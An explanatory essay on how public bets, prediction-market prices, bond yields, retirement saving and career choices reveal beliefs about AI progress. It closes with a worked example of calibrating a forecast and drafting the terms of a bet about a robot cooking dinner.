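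| Sceptic and opponent | Milestone | Break-even chance of the milestone | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy against McCarthy and Michie | Program beats Levy at chess | 50% | 1978 | Levy won |
| Tromp against Cook | Program beats Tromp at Go | 50% | End of 2010 | Tromp won |
| Christiano against Yudkowsky | AI wins olympiad gold | No money; 8% and 16% stated | 2025 | Yudkowsky won |
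| Litt against Schwartz | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 50% | End of 2026 | Schwartz won |
| Caplan against Barnett | A on five of six economics exams | 50% | January 2029 | Caplan expected to lose from March 2023 |
| Litt against Besiroglu | Autonomous *Annals*-level papers | 25% | March 2030 | Litt conceded in August 2026 |

The sceptics have two wins, three losses and one probable loss. This count is skewed against them because a sceptic can lose at any time before the deadline but can win only when it arrives. Kapor, for example, has been ahead since 2002 but cannot win until 2029. Early concessions skew the count further by bringing some later losses forward. Both bets in the count with deadlines after 2026 are on the losing side. Among the four with deadlines up to the end of 2026, each side has won two.

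Even a complete list of finished bets would leave out most forecasts, so it couldn't show how good expert opinion is as a whole. Two people bet only if they disagree, and they disagree most about milestones that are hard to call. Suppose experts agree that each of a hundred milestones has a 5% chance of arriving by 2030, and five arrive. The experts would be perfectly calibrated, but none of their forecasts would lead to a bet because nobody would take the other side. If everyone thinks a milestone is decades away and it arrives next year, that mistake would be missing from the list too, because nobody would have bet on it.

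The rows are also less independent than they look. Two of the losses are Litt's, and both came from the same sudden improvement in AI mathematics in 2026. The olympiad medal was an earlier step in the same development. Barnett and Besiroglu also appear repeatedly, because a few people who enjoy betting make many of the public bets. The table is better evidence of how fast AI learned mathematics than of how well sceptics in general judge AI.

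Well-known bets are also a biased sample. A professor who loses a bet three and a half years early because a machine has already reached the milestone makes a better story than one who collects 250 dollars in 2030 because no machine has. Most private bets between colleagues are forgotten, and the ones people retell are likely to be those with surprising endings.

Forecasts without money show the same effect in an extreme form. On 20 July 2026 a social media user called Myk posted a short piece of fiction in which the Riemann hypothesis falls on 21 November 2026. Independent checkers certified the proof on that day, and Zvi gives Myk credit for the prediction. In the same post, Gödel falls in February 2027, apparently meaning his incompleteness theorems, which were proved long ago and cannot be overturned. If 500 people had each picked a day at random from the next 500, there would have been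 a 63% chance that at least one of them picked the exact day of any given event in that period. Those who picked the wrong day would have had no reason to mention their guesses again.

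## Do markets, savings and career choices reveal the same beliefs?

Most people with strong opinions about AI never bet on it publicly, but they still decide whether to trade on a prediction market, lend money for thirty years, save for retirement or change jobs. Each decision can leave them worse off if they are wrong about AI. These decisions depend on different beliefs. A trader may have an opinion only about what a company will announce next year, whereas the value of a thirty-year loan depends on how the economy does over all thirty years.

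### Betting on an announcement

A prediction market sells contracts that work like de Finetti's tickets. Each pays one dollar if an event happens, so people read a price of 68 cents as a 68% chance. This reading is only approximate, because buying both sides of a contract usually costs more than a dollar. Early in 2026 Octagon AI listed a contract on OpenAI achieving AGI before 2030, with "Yes" at 48 cents and "No" at 57. A buyer of "No" breaks even on average if the chance of AGI is 43%. Someone who thinks the chance is 45% would expect to lose money on either side, so the prices give a range from 43% to 48%.

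Kalshi, one of the two biggest prediction markets, offers this contract and a broader one that covers any company. The table gives the OpenAI prices from April 2026, as listed in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, and the prices for any company from June, as listed in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*

| Who announces AGI | Before 2027 | Before 2028 | Before 2029 | Before 2030 | Before 2031 |
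|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April) | 15% | 26% | – | 44% | – |
| Any company (June) | – | – | 64% | 71% | 73% |

Both contracts pay out on an announcement. For the broader one, the company must explicitly say it has achieved AGI; claiming an "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" system doesn't count. A company might make the claim early to impress investors, or build AGI without calling it that. The Information found that traders on Manifold, who use play money, were evenly split on whether AGI itself would arrive before or after 2036. Someone could agree with them and still buy the announcement contract for 2030 at 71 cents.

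The June prices also imply about a one-in-three chance per year that some company announces AGI between June 2026 and the end of 2028. If no company has done so by the end of 2029, they imply only a 2 in 29 chance, or 7%, for 2030. It's hard to see why an announcement should become so much less likely.

Part of the answer may be the cost of delay, which affects these contracts as it does two-person bets. Suppose a trader thinks the chance of an announcement before 2031 is 80%, and the contract sells for 73 cents. At 4% interest, her 73 cents would grow to 87 in the four and a half years before the payout, which is more than the 80 cents she expects from the contract. So she doesn't buy it, and the price stays below her estimate.

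The same problem can keep the price of an unlikely event too high. If a contract on something impossible costs 10 cents, a sceptic can buy "No" for 90 cents and collect a dollar after four years. That is a return of 11%, compared with 17% from the savings account. A contract on a distant milestone can therefore trade at 10 cents even if traders think the milestone has no chance of happening. Some platforms reduce this distortion by paying interest on open positions. A contract can also have a strange price simply because few people trade it.

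Traders have also bet on which company will have the best AI at the end of the year. By 14 August 2026 they had traded more than 8.7 million dollars on Kalshi's contract, according to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). Anthropic's Claude stood at 66.2%, ChatGPT at 14.5% and xAI's Grok at 9.4%. Kalshi settles the contract by the LM Arena ranking, which is based on website visitors' votes for the better of two anonymous answers. A model such as OpenAI's Astra can be excellent at mathematical research without winning votes on everyday questions.

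By 13 October, prices on Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, gave Google a 70% chance of having the best AI model that month, compared with 23% for Anthropic, 3.5% for Meta and less than 1% for OpenAI (吳, 2026, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*). These prices show which company traders expected to lead, but not how capable they expected the models to be.

### Traders who already know

Traders with inside information don't need to forecast, and some OpenAI employees know about a model release before the public does. The Information reported that people had bet nearly 10 million dollars on a single OpenAI release. *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the company dismissed an employee in February 2026 after investigating the use of confidential information for trades on prediction markets. A financial analytics firm had identified 77 suspicious positions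 in 60 accounts, all on events involving OpenAI. Thirteen new accounts had bet more than 309,000 dollars in the hours before the company launched its web browser.

A suspicious trade could still be a lucky guess, but the profits from inside knowledge can be large. In May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer who, they allege, risked about 2.75 million dollars on Polymarket and made 1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Those bets were on Google's list of most-searched names, not on AI models (Reuters, *Google Engineer Charged with Insider Trading on Polymarket*, 2026).

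Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading hurts other traders but helps anyone who only wants an accurate price. That seems right for the last hours before a release. When the release is further off, outsiders who expect to lose to insiders may stop trading, and the price would then reflect less of what outsiders know. Insiders also make a market look better at forecasting than it is. If employees push a contract to 97 cents the night before a launch, that price will score very well. But it doesn't show that anyone can predict AI progress, since knowing next week's product schedule is little help in predicting a milestone in 2030.

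### What should interest rates do?

Government bonds involve far more money than any AI contract, and people who buy long-term bonds have to consider what money will be worth to them decades from now. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that these investors would demand higher interest if they expected AI either to make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or to cause human extinction.

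People generally prefer a steady standard of living to a poor year followed by a rich one. If they expect to be much richer later, an extra dollar will matter less to them later than it does now, so they save less and borrow more. If they expect to be dead, they have no reason to save. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) should rise.

Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule, named after the same Frank Ramsey who measured beliefs by bets. In a simple form it says that

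*r* ≈ *ρ* + *θg* + *δ*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how impatient people are, *g* is the growth they expect in their consumption, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. The number *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With *θ* = 1, a person who is twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. The table assumes that value and sets *ρ* at 1%.

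| What people expect | Growth | Yearly chance of extinction | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 0% | 31% |
| Serious danger | 2% | 10% | 13% |

Few investors would be certain of either extreme, but a smaller probability would also raise interest rates. Suppose a lender making a thirty-year loan thinks there is a 50% chance that he will be dead, or too rich to care, when the repayment is due. To make up for this, he needs twice the repayment if he is alive and still needs the money, which adds about 2.3 percentage points a year to the interest rate. If he thinks the chance is only 10%, the addition is about 0.35 points, which would be hard to tell apart from the effect of government borrowing or a change in central bank policy.

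In their original online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also uses interest rates to test what investors believe, along with share prices, since companies that AGI could replace should be cheap if investors expect it. Chow and colleagues trust share prices less because fast growth would raise both company profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, and the prospect of extinction would lower share prices.

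The low rates are good evidence that investors were not close to certain of transformative AI, but much weaker evidence against the view that they gave it a one in ten chance.

The argument also depends on growth and interest rates moving together in practice. Chow and colleagues found that in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation and that the data points overlap. The American data start in 1999, so they cover barely one 20-year period. Chow and colleagues got similar results using professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries, but none of this evidence comes from an economy transformed by AI.

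Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on interest rates depends on the kind of growth. If growth means more of what people already own, an extra dollar will matter less to them later. But if it means a medical treatment that adds twenty healthy years and that nobody can buy today, people have a reason to save for it, which would push interest rates down.

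### Bonds and new models

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined how the yields of US government bonds (the return a buyer earns at the current price) changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Chow and colleagues' argument implies that news that transformative AI is closer should raise long-term yields. Yields fell instead, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

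Andrews and Farboodi then separated the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI earlier or later. The fall in yields was statistically significant only when the date had moved earlier, and yields did not rise when it had moved later. The fall didn't depend on any one, two or three releases. So investors seem to react to AI progress, but in the opposite direction from the one the simple argument predicts.

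Taken at face value, the Ramsey rule implies that the releases made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme future. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.098 points. (The second figure is twice the first because they set *θ* at 2.) If these changes lasted, thirty releases would have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by almost 3 points. Investors in 2022 would have had to believe that the chance of extinction or unlimited abundance was at least 3% per year, which is hard to reconcile with the low interest rates at the time. Either the falls mostly reversed after the six weeks or something else caused them.

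Economists have proposed several other causes:

- AI may make the owners of risky assets richer while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate still falls to near zero.
- The gains from AI may go to wealthy households, which save a large share of their income and so increase the demand for safe bonds.
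- Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* presents research on this possibility by Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author.

An earlier model by the same economist, Maresca (2025), gave the opposite result. In that model, households compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, and interest rates rise well before any breakthrough. A follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), compares open AI models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which a company keeps to itself. Andrews and Farboodi report that yields fell around the closed releases and rose around the open ones. The speed of AI progress alone would not easily explain that difference.

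Economists don't yet agree on which way interest rates should move, so we can't infer from a bond yield whether investors expect rapid growth, extinction or neither. A two-person bet at least has written terms that specify which outcome each side is backing.

### Pensions and loans

Some individuals say they have made the same choice as the investors in Chow and colleagues' argument. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he doesn't put money into a retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the same magazine that he expects everything to be automated by the time he could draw on retirement savings, if people are still here. Not saving for retirement could therefore reflect an expectation of either doom or abundance.

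A simple model shows how strong the belief has to be. Suppose a woman earns money during the first half of her adult life and lives on her savings during the second. Savings earn no interest, and she values money logarithmically, as in the Kelly rule. Let *s* be the chance that the second half is an ordinary one in which savings matter. If she saves a fraction *f* of her income, she wants to maximise

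ln(1 − *f*) + *s* ln(*f*)

and the best choice is *f* = *s*/(1 + *s*).

| Chance that savings will matter | Best share of income to save |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 5% |

Someone who gives AI a 50% chance of making savings pointless should still save two thirds as much as someone who ignores AI. Stopping completely makes sense only for a person who is nearly certain, or who has something else to live on, such as a house, a state pension or a wealthy spouse. People also stop saving because they have children or debts. And someone who closes a retirement account may have moved the money to an ordinary account, where they can use it sooner.

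When Bryan Caplan announced his second end-of-the-world bet, he wrote that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years. He thinks pessimists obviously would if they took their own view seriously.

This is a fair challenge to someone who is 95% sure of doom within ten years, but not to someone who puts it at 50%. At an interest rate of 7.2%, a debt doubles in ten years, so a person with a 50% chance of being alive to repay it expects to repay what they borrowed. If their income is steady and they care as much about spending later as about spending now, they gain nothing from the loan. Someone who is 95% sure of doom expects to repay only 10 cents for each dollar borrowed, so the loan looks well worth taking.

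Even then, few banks offer loans that let borrowers delay repayment. Ordinary borrowers have to start repaying the next month. On a ten-year loan of 100,000 dollars at 10%, the payments are about 1,320 dollars a month, so someone who expects the world to end after five years would have paid about 79,000 dollars by then. Lenders also limit how much people can borrow, and Greg Colbourn said banks wouldn't lend to him at all.

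Many pessimists also hope to prevent the disaster. They may prefer working on that to going on a spending spree, and going bankrupt would make them less effective. They may also plan for the futures in which the disaster doesn't happen, because their plans matter only in those futures.

### Giving up equity or a career

Some people have risked much more than a bettor's stake. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares worth about 1.7 million dollars as a result, which he put at roughly 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition and let him keep the shares, but he couldn't count on that when he refused.

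Such a choice is hard to explain as a pose. But it reveals a belief that he might need to criticise OpenAI in public, and that the freedom to do so was worth more to him than the money. Someone who thought the chance of catastrophe was 10% could have made the same choice as someone who thought it was 70%.

A move into AI safety work has the same limitation. A programmer who gives up a high salary for it, like the writer who offered Samo Burja a bet, must think the danger is real and that their work could help. They don't need to think the danger is likely, since many people would consider a 5% chance of extinction enough reason to switch. They may also find the work more interesting, or want to be near friends who do it.

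Decisions about training depend more directly on dates. Suppose a degree takes five years, costs 150,000 dollars in fees and lost income, and then raises the graduate's salary by 30,000 a year. It pays for itself after five years of work, so it is worth starting only if the profession survives for about ten years. A student who drops out because of AI is in effect predicting that it won't. But students drop out for many reasons, and some may blame AI to avoid admitting a more embarrassing one, such as failing an exam.

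### Charity and reputation

Bettors on Long Bets, the site that hosts Mitchell Kapor's bet with Ray Kurzweil, can't profit personally because the winnings go to charity. This removes greed as a motive, but it can also make losing painless. Suppose a woman planned to give 1,000 dollars to her favourite charity. She instead bets it at even odds against a man who would otherwise have given nothing. If she wins, her charity gets 2,000 dollars. If she loses, his charity gets the 2,000, and if she thinks it does half as much good per dollar, she values that as much as the gift she had planned. Leaving aside the delay, she can't lose, so her accepting the bet is no evidence of what she believes. She would give up more by betting if she had planned to spend the money on herself.

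Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, has staked his reputation instead. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be 95. He dated many of them "no earlier than" a certain year. For instance, he expected no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

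The list has an advantage over a single bet because readers can check many predictions by the same person. But Brooks gives dates without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him or say whether he is calibrated. He also judges the results himself, and people could disagree about whether a robot is as faithful as a dog.

For a well-known forecaster, such a record can easily cost more than a small bet. If a consultant earns 200,000 dollars a year from advice about AI and a famous mistake loses her 1% of one year's work, she loses 2,000 dollars, eight times the 250 dollars Tamay Besiroglu staked against Daniel Litt. She loses that money only if the prediction was clear enough to be proved wrong, her clients remember it, and they care whether she was right. The owner of an anonymous account has no clients to lose, and so risks more by betting 250 dollars than by posting a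 hundred predictions.

Reputation can also reward exaggeration. Suppose a startling prediction would bring the consultant $10,000 of extra work if it came true and lose her $500 if it didn't. She would break even at a probability of 500/10,500, or about 5%, so she would expect to gain by announcing it even if she gave it only a 10% chance. A yearly scorecard like Brooks's makes it harder to profit from exaggeration, because clients who look up a successful prediction will see the failed ones on the same page.

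## How can someone test their own forecast with a bet?

A forecaster can also use bets to check a prediction before sharing it. Suppose that in January 2027 Ruth, a history teacher, estimates a 50% chance that a robot run by an AI system will cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen by the end of 2029. She wants to find out whether she really believes that estimate, and then bet on it.

### A bet without an opponent

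Ruth begins by imagining two ways to win 1,000 dollars. In one, she gets the money in January 2030 if a robot has cooked the dinner. In the other, she gets it on the same day if she draws a white ball from a bag of 100 balls. She then varies the number of white balls:

1. With 20 white balls, she would rather bet on the robot, so she thinks the dinner is more than 20% likely.
2. With 80, she would rather have the bag, so she thinks it is less than 80% likely.
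3. With 40 she prefers the robot, and with 60 the bag.
4. With 50 she can't choose, so her probability is about 50%.

If she had clearly preferred the bag at 50, her stated forecast would have been too high, and she would have kept removing white balls.

The procedure comes from decision analysis, a method of breaking a hard choice into its options, uncertainties and goals. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) describes how analysts at the Stanford Research Institute questioned experts in this way, using a wheel with two coloured sectors instead of a bag. According to *Improve Your Estimations with the Equivalent Bet Test* (2019), the consultant Douglas Hubbard reintroduced the idea in his 2007 book *How to Measure Anything* and called it the equivalent bet test.

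Ruth could have just asked herself for a number, but Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978) report in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* that many people who prefer to give a number straight away later have little confidence in it. The two researchers also liked the wheel because it shows the chance that an event won't happen next to the chance that it will.

The robot bet and the bag pay the same prize on the same date, so neither Ruth's attitude to risk nor the delay affects her choice. But like an ordinary bet, the test gives the wrong probability if the event changes how much money is worth to the person taking it. A professional cook, for example, might need money twice as much if robots could do her job. If she thought the dinner was 50% likely, she would value the robot bet at 0.5 × 2 = 1. She would value a bag with a share *q* of white balls at *q* × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5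 × 1) = 1.5*q*, so she would be indifferent at 67 white balls instead of 50. Ruth's job doesn't depend on robots, so she can treat her 50 white balls as a forecast of 50%.

### Does the test improve calibration?

Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2014), in *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory*, compared a paid version of the test with two other methods. They showed 113 students two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds, asked which had more dots, and measured each student's confidence in the answer. One group simply rated their confidence. Another chose between payments based on a proper scoring rule. Students in the third group each had a ticket that paid if their answer was right, and stated the lowest chance of winning a lottery that they would accept in exchange for it.

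The third group's confidence was closest to what a statistical model predicted from how well they could tell the circles apart. But students were overconfident under all three methods. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right 86.9% of the time.

The test has less of an advantage in other comparisons. Hollard, Massoni and Vergnaud (2016), in *In search of good probability assessors*, also ranked it best overall, but found that asking without payment produced accurate answers too. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), in *Experimental methods*, reviewed the research and concluded that complicated paid methods don't systematically do better than simply asking. In the experiment in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, people found a version of the lottery exchange the hardest method to understand, and their answers were no more accurate on average than those of people who received a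 flat fee. Charness and colleagues consider a list of simple choices the easiest version to follow, and Ruth's questions about the bag are close to such a list.

None of these experiments shows that the test would make a forecast about 2029 more accurate. The essay *how the equivalent bet test actually works* argues that the test only helps people put a number on an opinion they have already formed, since imagining a bag of balls provides no new evidence about robots. Its author finds the test useful but admits having no data on whether it works.

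Analytics' *Explaining ‘How to Measure Anything’* (2014), which Hubbard co-wrote, draws on data from more than 900 people who took his firm's half-day course in estimating probabilities. Before the course, they might be right less than 60% of the time when they said they were 90% certain. Afterwards, about 80% of them were nearly perfectly calibrated. These are the firm's figures for its own training, and they don't separate the effect of the equivalent bet from that of the other exercises. In *Does “calibrated probability assessment” training work?*, a reader describes asking Hubbard for published evidence that practice on trivia improves more serious forecasts. Hubbard's suggestions included his book and a Wikipedia page that the reader had found to rely on a single study from 1980.

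### From one date to four

Staël von Holstein and Matheson warn that people often give much the same probability to an event whether they have a month or a year in mind. They suggest asking about periods of different lengths, so Ruth repeats the test for several deadlines. She keeps each date fixed and varies the number of white balls. In the experiment in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, this kind of question gave slightly but consistently better results than fixing the probability and asking for the matching value.

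Ruth should leave 2029 until last, because people who start with their 50% point tend to stay too close to it when they answer the other questions. She ends up with probabilities of 10% by the end of 2027, 30% by 2028, 50% by 2029 and 75% by 2032.

These numbers imply a 20% chance that the first dinner comes in 2028 and the same chance that it comes in 2029. If she much prefers a prize that depends on 2029 to one that depends on 2028, she has made a mistake somewhere. She should also be indifferent between a prize for "2030 to 2032" and one for "later or never", since each has a 25% chance.

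Ruth can also check her figures for later years by working out the yearly chances they imply. If no robot has succeeded by the end of 2028, her forecast gives a 20/70 chance, or 29%, that one will in 2029. If none has succeeded by the end of 2029, it gives a 50% chance over the next three years, which is only about 21% a year. The drop may be reasonable, because three years of failure would suggest that the task is harder than she thought. If she can't think of a reason for it, she should raise her 2032 figure to about 82%, which keeps the chance at 29% a year.

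Staël von Holstein and Matheson also recommend looking back from an imagined future. Ruth pretends that it is 2033, that no robot has cooked the dinner, and that she has to explain why. She might think of a safety law that keeps robots away from stoves, or a manufacturer that goes bankrupt. If she had assumed such things wouldn't happen, her 75% was too high. She then imagines that a robot succeeded in 2027 and explains how, because a vivid story about failure can distort a forecast as easily as one about success.

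### Buying and selling prices

Ruth can now turn each probability into stakes. The table shows the fair split of a 1,000-dollar pot and the prices at which she should trade a ticket that pays 100 dollars if a robot succeeds by the deadline. The prices assume that a third party holds both sides' money without interest and that she could earn 4% a year elsewhere.

| Deadline (end of year) | Probability | Fair stakes, Ruth and opponent | Highest buying price | Lowest selling price |
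|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | $100 and $900 | $9.60 | $13.50 |
| 2028 | 30% | $300 and $700 | $27.70 | $35.30 |
| 2029 | 50% | $500 and $500 | $44.40 | $55.60 |
| 2032 | 75% | $750 and $250 | $59.30 | $80.20 |

The two prices differ because the buyer and seller both have money tied up. If Ruth sells the 2029 ticket for $55.60, she must add $44.40 of her own to guarantee the buyer's $100. The delay alone therefore explains a gap of about $4 for 2027 and $21 for 2032.

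Suppose Ruth asks herself what prices she would really accept and finds that she would buy the 2029 ticket for up to 42 dollars and sell it for 58 or more. The delay explains 11 dollars of that 16-dollar gap, so her opinion is fairly definite. She would buy the 2027 ticket for up to 3 dollars and sell it for 25 or more. The delay explains only 4 dollars of that 22-dollar gap, so her opinion about 2027 is less definite.

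A gap that wide may mean she is afraid of betting against someone who knows more. She can check by imagining that the other side is a fellow teacher instead of a robot engineer. If her prices move closer together, she was being cautious about her opponent. If they stay far apart, she has no settled opinion about 2027 and should either research it further or publish a range, such as 3% to 25%. A narrow gap shows that she has a definite opinion, which may still be wrong.

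### Writing the bet

Ruth's neighbour Karl thinks a robot chef by 2029 is unlikely and agrees to bet. To write the terms, they can use what Staël von Holstein and Matheson call the clairvoyance test, which is whether somebody who could see the future would be able to settle the question without asking what it meant. "Will a robot cook dinner?" fails, because the clairvoyant would have to ask whether heating a frozen pizza counts. Ruth and Karl settle on these terms:

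| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Task | The robot makes soup, a main course and a dessert for four from raw ingredients within three hours. |
| Standard | It succeeds in at least eight of ten home kitchens that are new to it, with one attempt in each. |
| Human help | Someone may put the shopping on the counter and give the robot the menu. Nobody may steer it remotely, or touch it once it has started. |
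| Cost | Each successful dinner costs at most $1,000 in January 2027 prices, counting the cost of failed attempts. |
| Evidence | Ruth gives the judge full recordings by 31 December 2029, from her own test or somebody else's. |
| Judge | A cooking teacher whom both accept, and who has no money on the result, decides. |
| Appeal | The loser has 30 days to appeal to a second cook, whose decision is final. |
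| Payment | Ruth stakes $400 and Karl $600. A friend keeps the money in a savings account, and the winner takes all of it with the interest. |
| Early end | Either side can concede at any time and let the other take the money. If one of them dies, both stakes go back. |

The cost limit has to include failures. Suppose a company films 100 dinners at 300 dollars each, has eight successes, and publishes only the ten recordings that contain them. The published dinners cost 300 dollars each, but the company spent 3,750 dollars per success. Someone commenting on Besiroglu's market page for his bet with Daniel Litt asked whether thousands of AI systems could try and a few succeed, or whether the average cost of a good paper had to stay within the limit. The page's update on whether AI had to succeed repeatedly came two months after the bet, when people were already trading on it. Ruth and Karl should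 settle such questions before either of them pays.

Someone testing their forecast with a bet can borrow the appeals process from Bryan Caplan's bet on whether an AI system would earn As on his economics exams. Under the terms in Caplan, *AI Bet!*, his opponent, Matthew Barnett, can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok if he thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair. Tabarrok can replace the exam with an earlier one. If he excludes more than four exams, the bet is off and Barnett gets his money back.

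The payment terms of that bet are less clear. Barnett paid his 500 dollars in advance, and Caplan "owes" him 500 if the AI succeeds. Taken literally, Caplan would only be returning Barnett's own money. They presumably meant that Caplan would pay 1,000 in all, and stating the total would have been safer. They also adjusted their terms in advance for expected inflation. Ruth and Karl's stakes earn interest, so only their cost limit needs this adjustment. With inflation at 3% a year, 1,000 dollars would buy only about 915 dollars' worth of cooking by the end of 2029, so fixing the limit at 1,000 would slightly favour Karl.

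Karl might prefer to replace the judge with a published benchmark for household robots. That would avoid arguments about soup, but the bet would then depend on whoever runs the benchmark. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) records corrections, method changes and replacements on several well-known AI benchmarks, including METR's measure of task length.

Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its test. A system whose task length was twice another's on the old version typically had one about 2.3 times as long on the new version, so no single conversion factor can turn old results into new ones. Seven systems are also too few to work out a more complicated rule very precisely. Two people who had bet on "a ten-hour task on METR's test" without naming a version could both have claimed to be right. Scores also depend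 on the instructions a system receives, the computing power it may use and the method of grading, so a bet should specify those too.

Cancelling the bet if the publisher withdraws the benchmark can be unfair to the person betting on AI, because publishers may withdraw a benchmark when AI systems have become too good at it. Suppose Ruth thinks robots have a 50% chance of reaching the required score, but that in half of those cases the publisher will withdraw the test first. She would then win 25% of the time, lose 50% of the time and get her money back otherwise. In the cases where the bet isn't cancelled, her chance of winning is only one in three. A better rule is to save a copy of the test, which the judge can run if the publisher withdraws the original. If a correction shows that some of the tasks were impossible, the judge can leave them out and calculate the score from the rest.

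Once the terms are final, Ruth should repeat the bag test using their exact wording. She would lose if a robot could cook the dinners but nobody filmed ten of them, which might happen. If this possibility lowers her probability to 35%, she should turn down Karl's terms, which break even at 40%, even though she hasn't changed her mind about robots.

### How much to stake

If Ruth's answer is still 50%, she expects to gain 0.5 × 600 − 0.5 × 400 = 100 dollars. She couldn't have used her own fair odds, because with 500 dollars on each side she would expect to gain nothing and have no reason to bet.

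The amount should be large enough that she would spend an evening checking what the latest robots can do before risking it, but small enough that her answer depends on her forecast rather than on fear of losing her savings. The table gives the lowest probability at which she should accept the bet if she has 20,000 dollars and follows the logarithmic rule.

| Ruth's stake | Karl's stake | Probability Ruth needs |
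|---|---|---|
| $40 | $60 | 40.1% |
| $400 | $600 | 40.6% |
| $4,000 | $6,000 | 46.0% |
| $10,000 | $15,000 | 55.3% |

If Ruth stakes 400 dollars, her attitude to risk changes the answer by less than one percentage point. She should refuse to stake 10,000 dollars. A 40-dollar stake would distort her answer even less, but she might happily lose that much for the fun of arguing with Karl. The 4,000-dollar bet would have a higher expected profit, but a 400-dollar stake is better for testing her forecast.

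### Keeping a record

The bet alone shows only that Ruth put the chance above about 40%, so she should write down all four probabilities, the date, her buying and selling prices and her reasons, and keep them with the terms. If she changes her mind, she adds a new dated forecast and leaves the old one unchanged. If Karl concedes early, he pays, but the forecast stays open until a robot meets the terms or the deadline passes.

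If a robot succeeds in June 2029, Ruth's Brier scores will be 0.01 for 2027, 0.09 for 2028, 0.25 for 2029 and 0.06 for 2032, for an average of about 0.10. That is a good score, but it comes from a single event.

Suppose Ruth often calls things 85% likely, and Karl suspects that only 70% of them happen. To judge her calibration, they count how many of these forecasts turn out correct. They call her overconfident if the count is at or below a cutoff about halfway between the counts expected at 85% and at 70%.

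| Forecasts at 85% | Correct forecasts at or below which Karl calls her overconfident | Chance of blaming her if 85% come true | Chance of missing the problem if 70% come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 17% | 24% |
| 40 | 31 | 14% | 11% |
| 80 | 62 | 5% | 5% |

A forecaster needs about 80 resolved forecasts, all made at about 85% confidence, to keep the chance of each kind of mistake down to one in twenty. Checking five different levels of confidence may take several hundred.

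The calculation also assumes the outcomes are independent. If her forecasts come in groups of five about the same technology, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.3 (where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), she needs 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many forecasts, or about 176. Forecasts about AI benchmarks can easily overlap in this way. METR's programme produced 52 of the 71 measurements Costa collected.

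If Ruth makes one 85% forecast every two weeks about something that will be settled within a month or two, she will have nearly 80 results by the time Karl's bet ends. She can't get that many from bets that take three years each. The results can show whether she habitually sounds too sure, though they may not show how well she forecasts three years ahead.

### Signs of a bad test

Even a carefully recorded bet can fail to test a forecast if its terms leave a loophole. Suppose Ruth and Karl had forgotten to require raw ingredients, and Ruth noticed that she would win if a robot just heated ready meals, which she thinks is 90% likely by 2029. She would gladly stake 400 dollars against 600, and onlookers would think she was confident in robot cooks when she was betting on the loophole. To prevent this, Ruth and Karl can each write down several borderline dinners before signing, such as one where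 the robot drops the soup and starts again, and decide separately who would win. If their answers differ, they need to rewrite the terms.

Ruth should also check whether her decision depends on the odds. If she believes the chance is 50%, she should be willing to risk 400 dollars to win 600, but not 600 to win 400. If she would also risk 900 to win 100 on the robot, she either thinks the chance is well above 50% or wants something besides the money, such as attention or a chance to annoy Karl. If she would bet at any odds, her acceptance is not evidence of how likely she thinks the dinner is.
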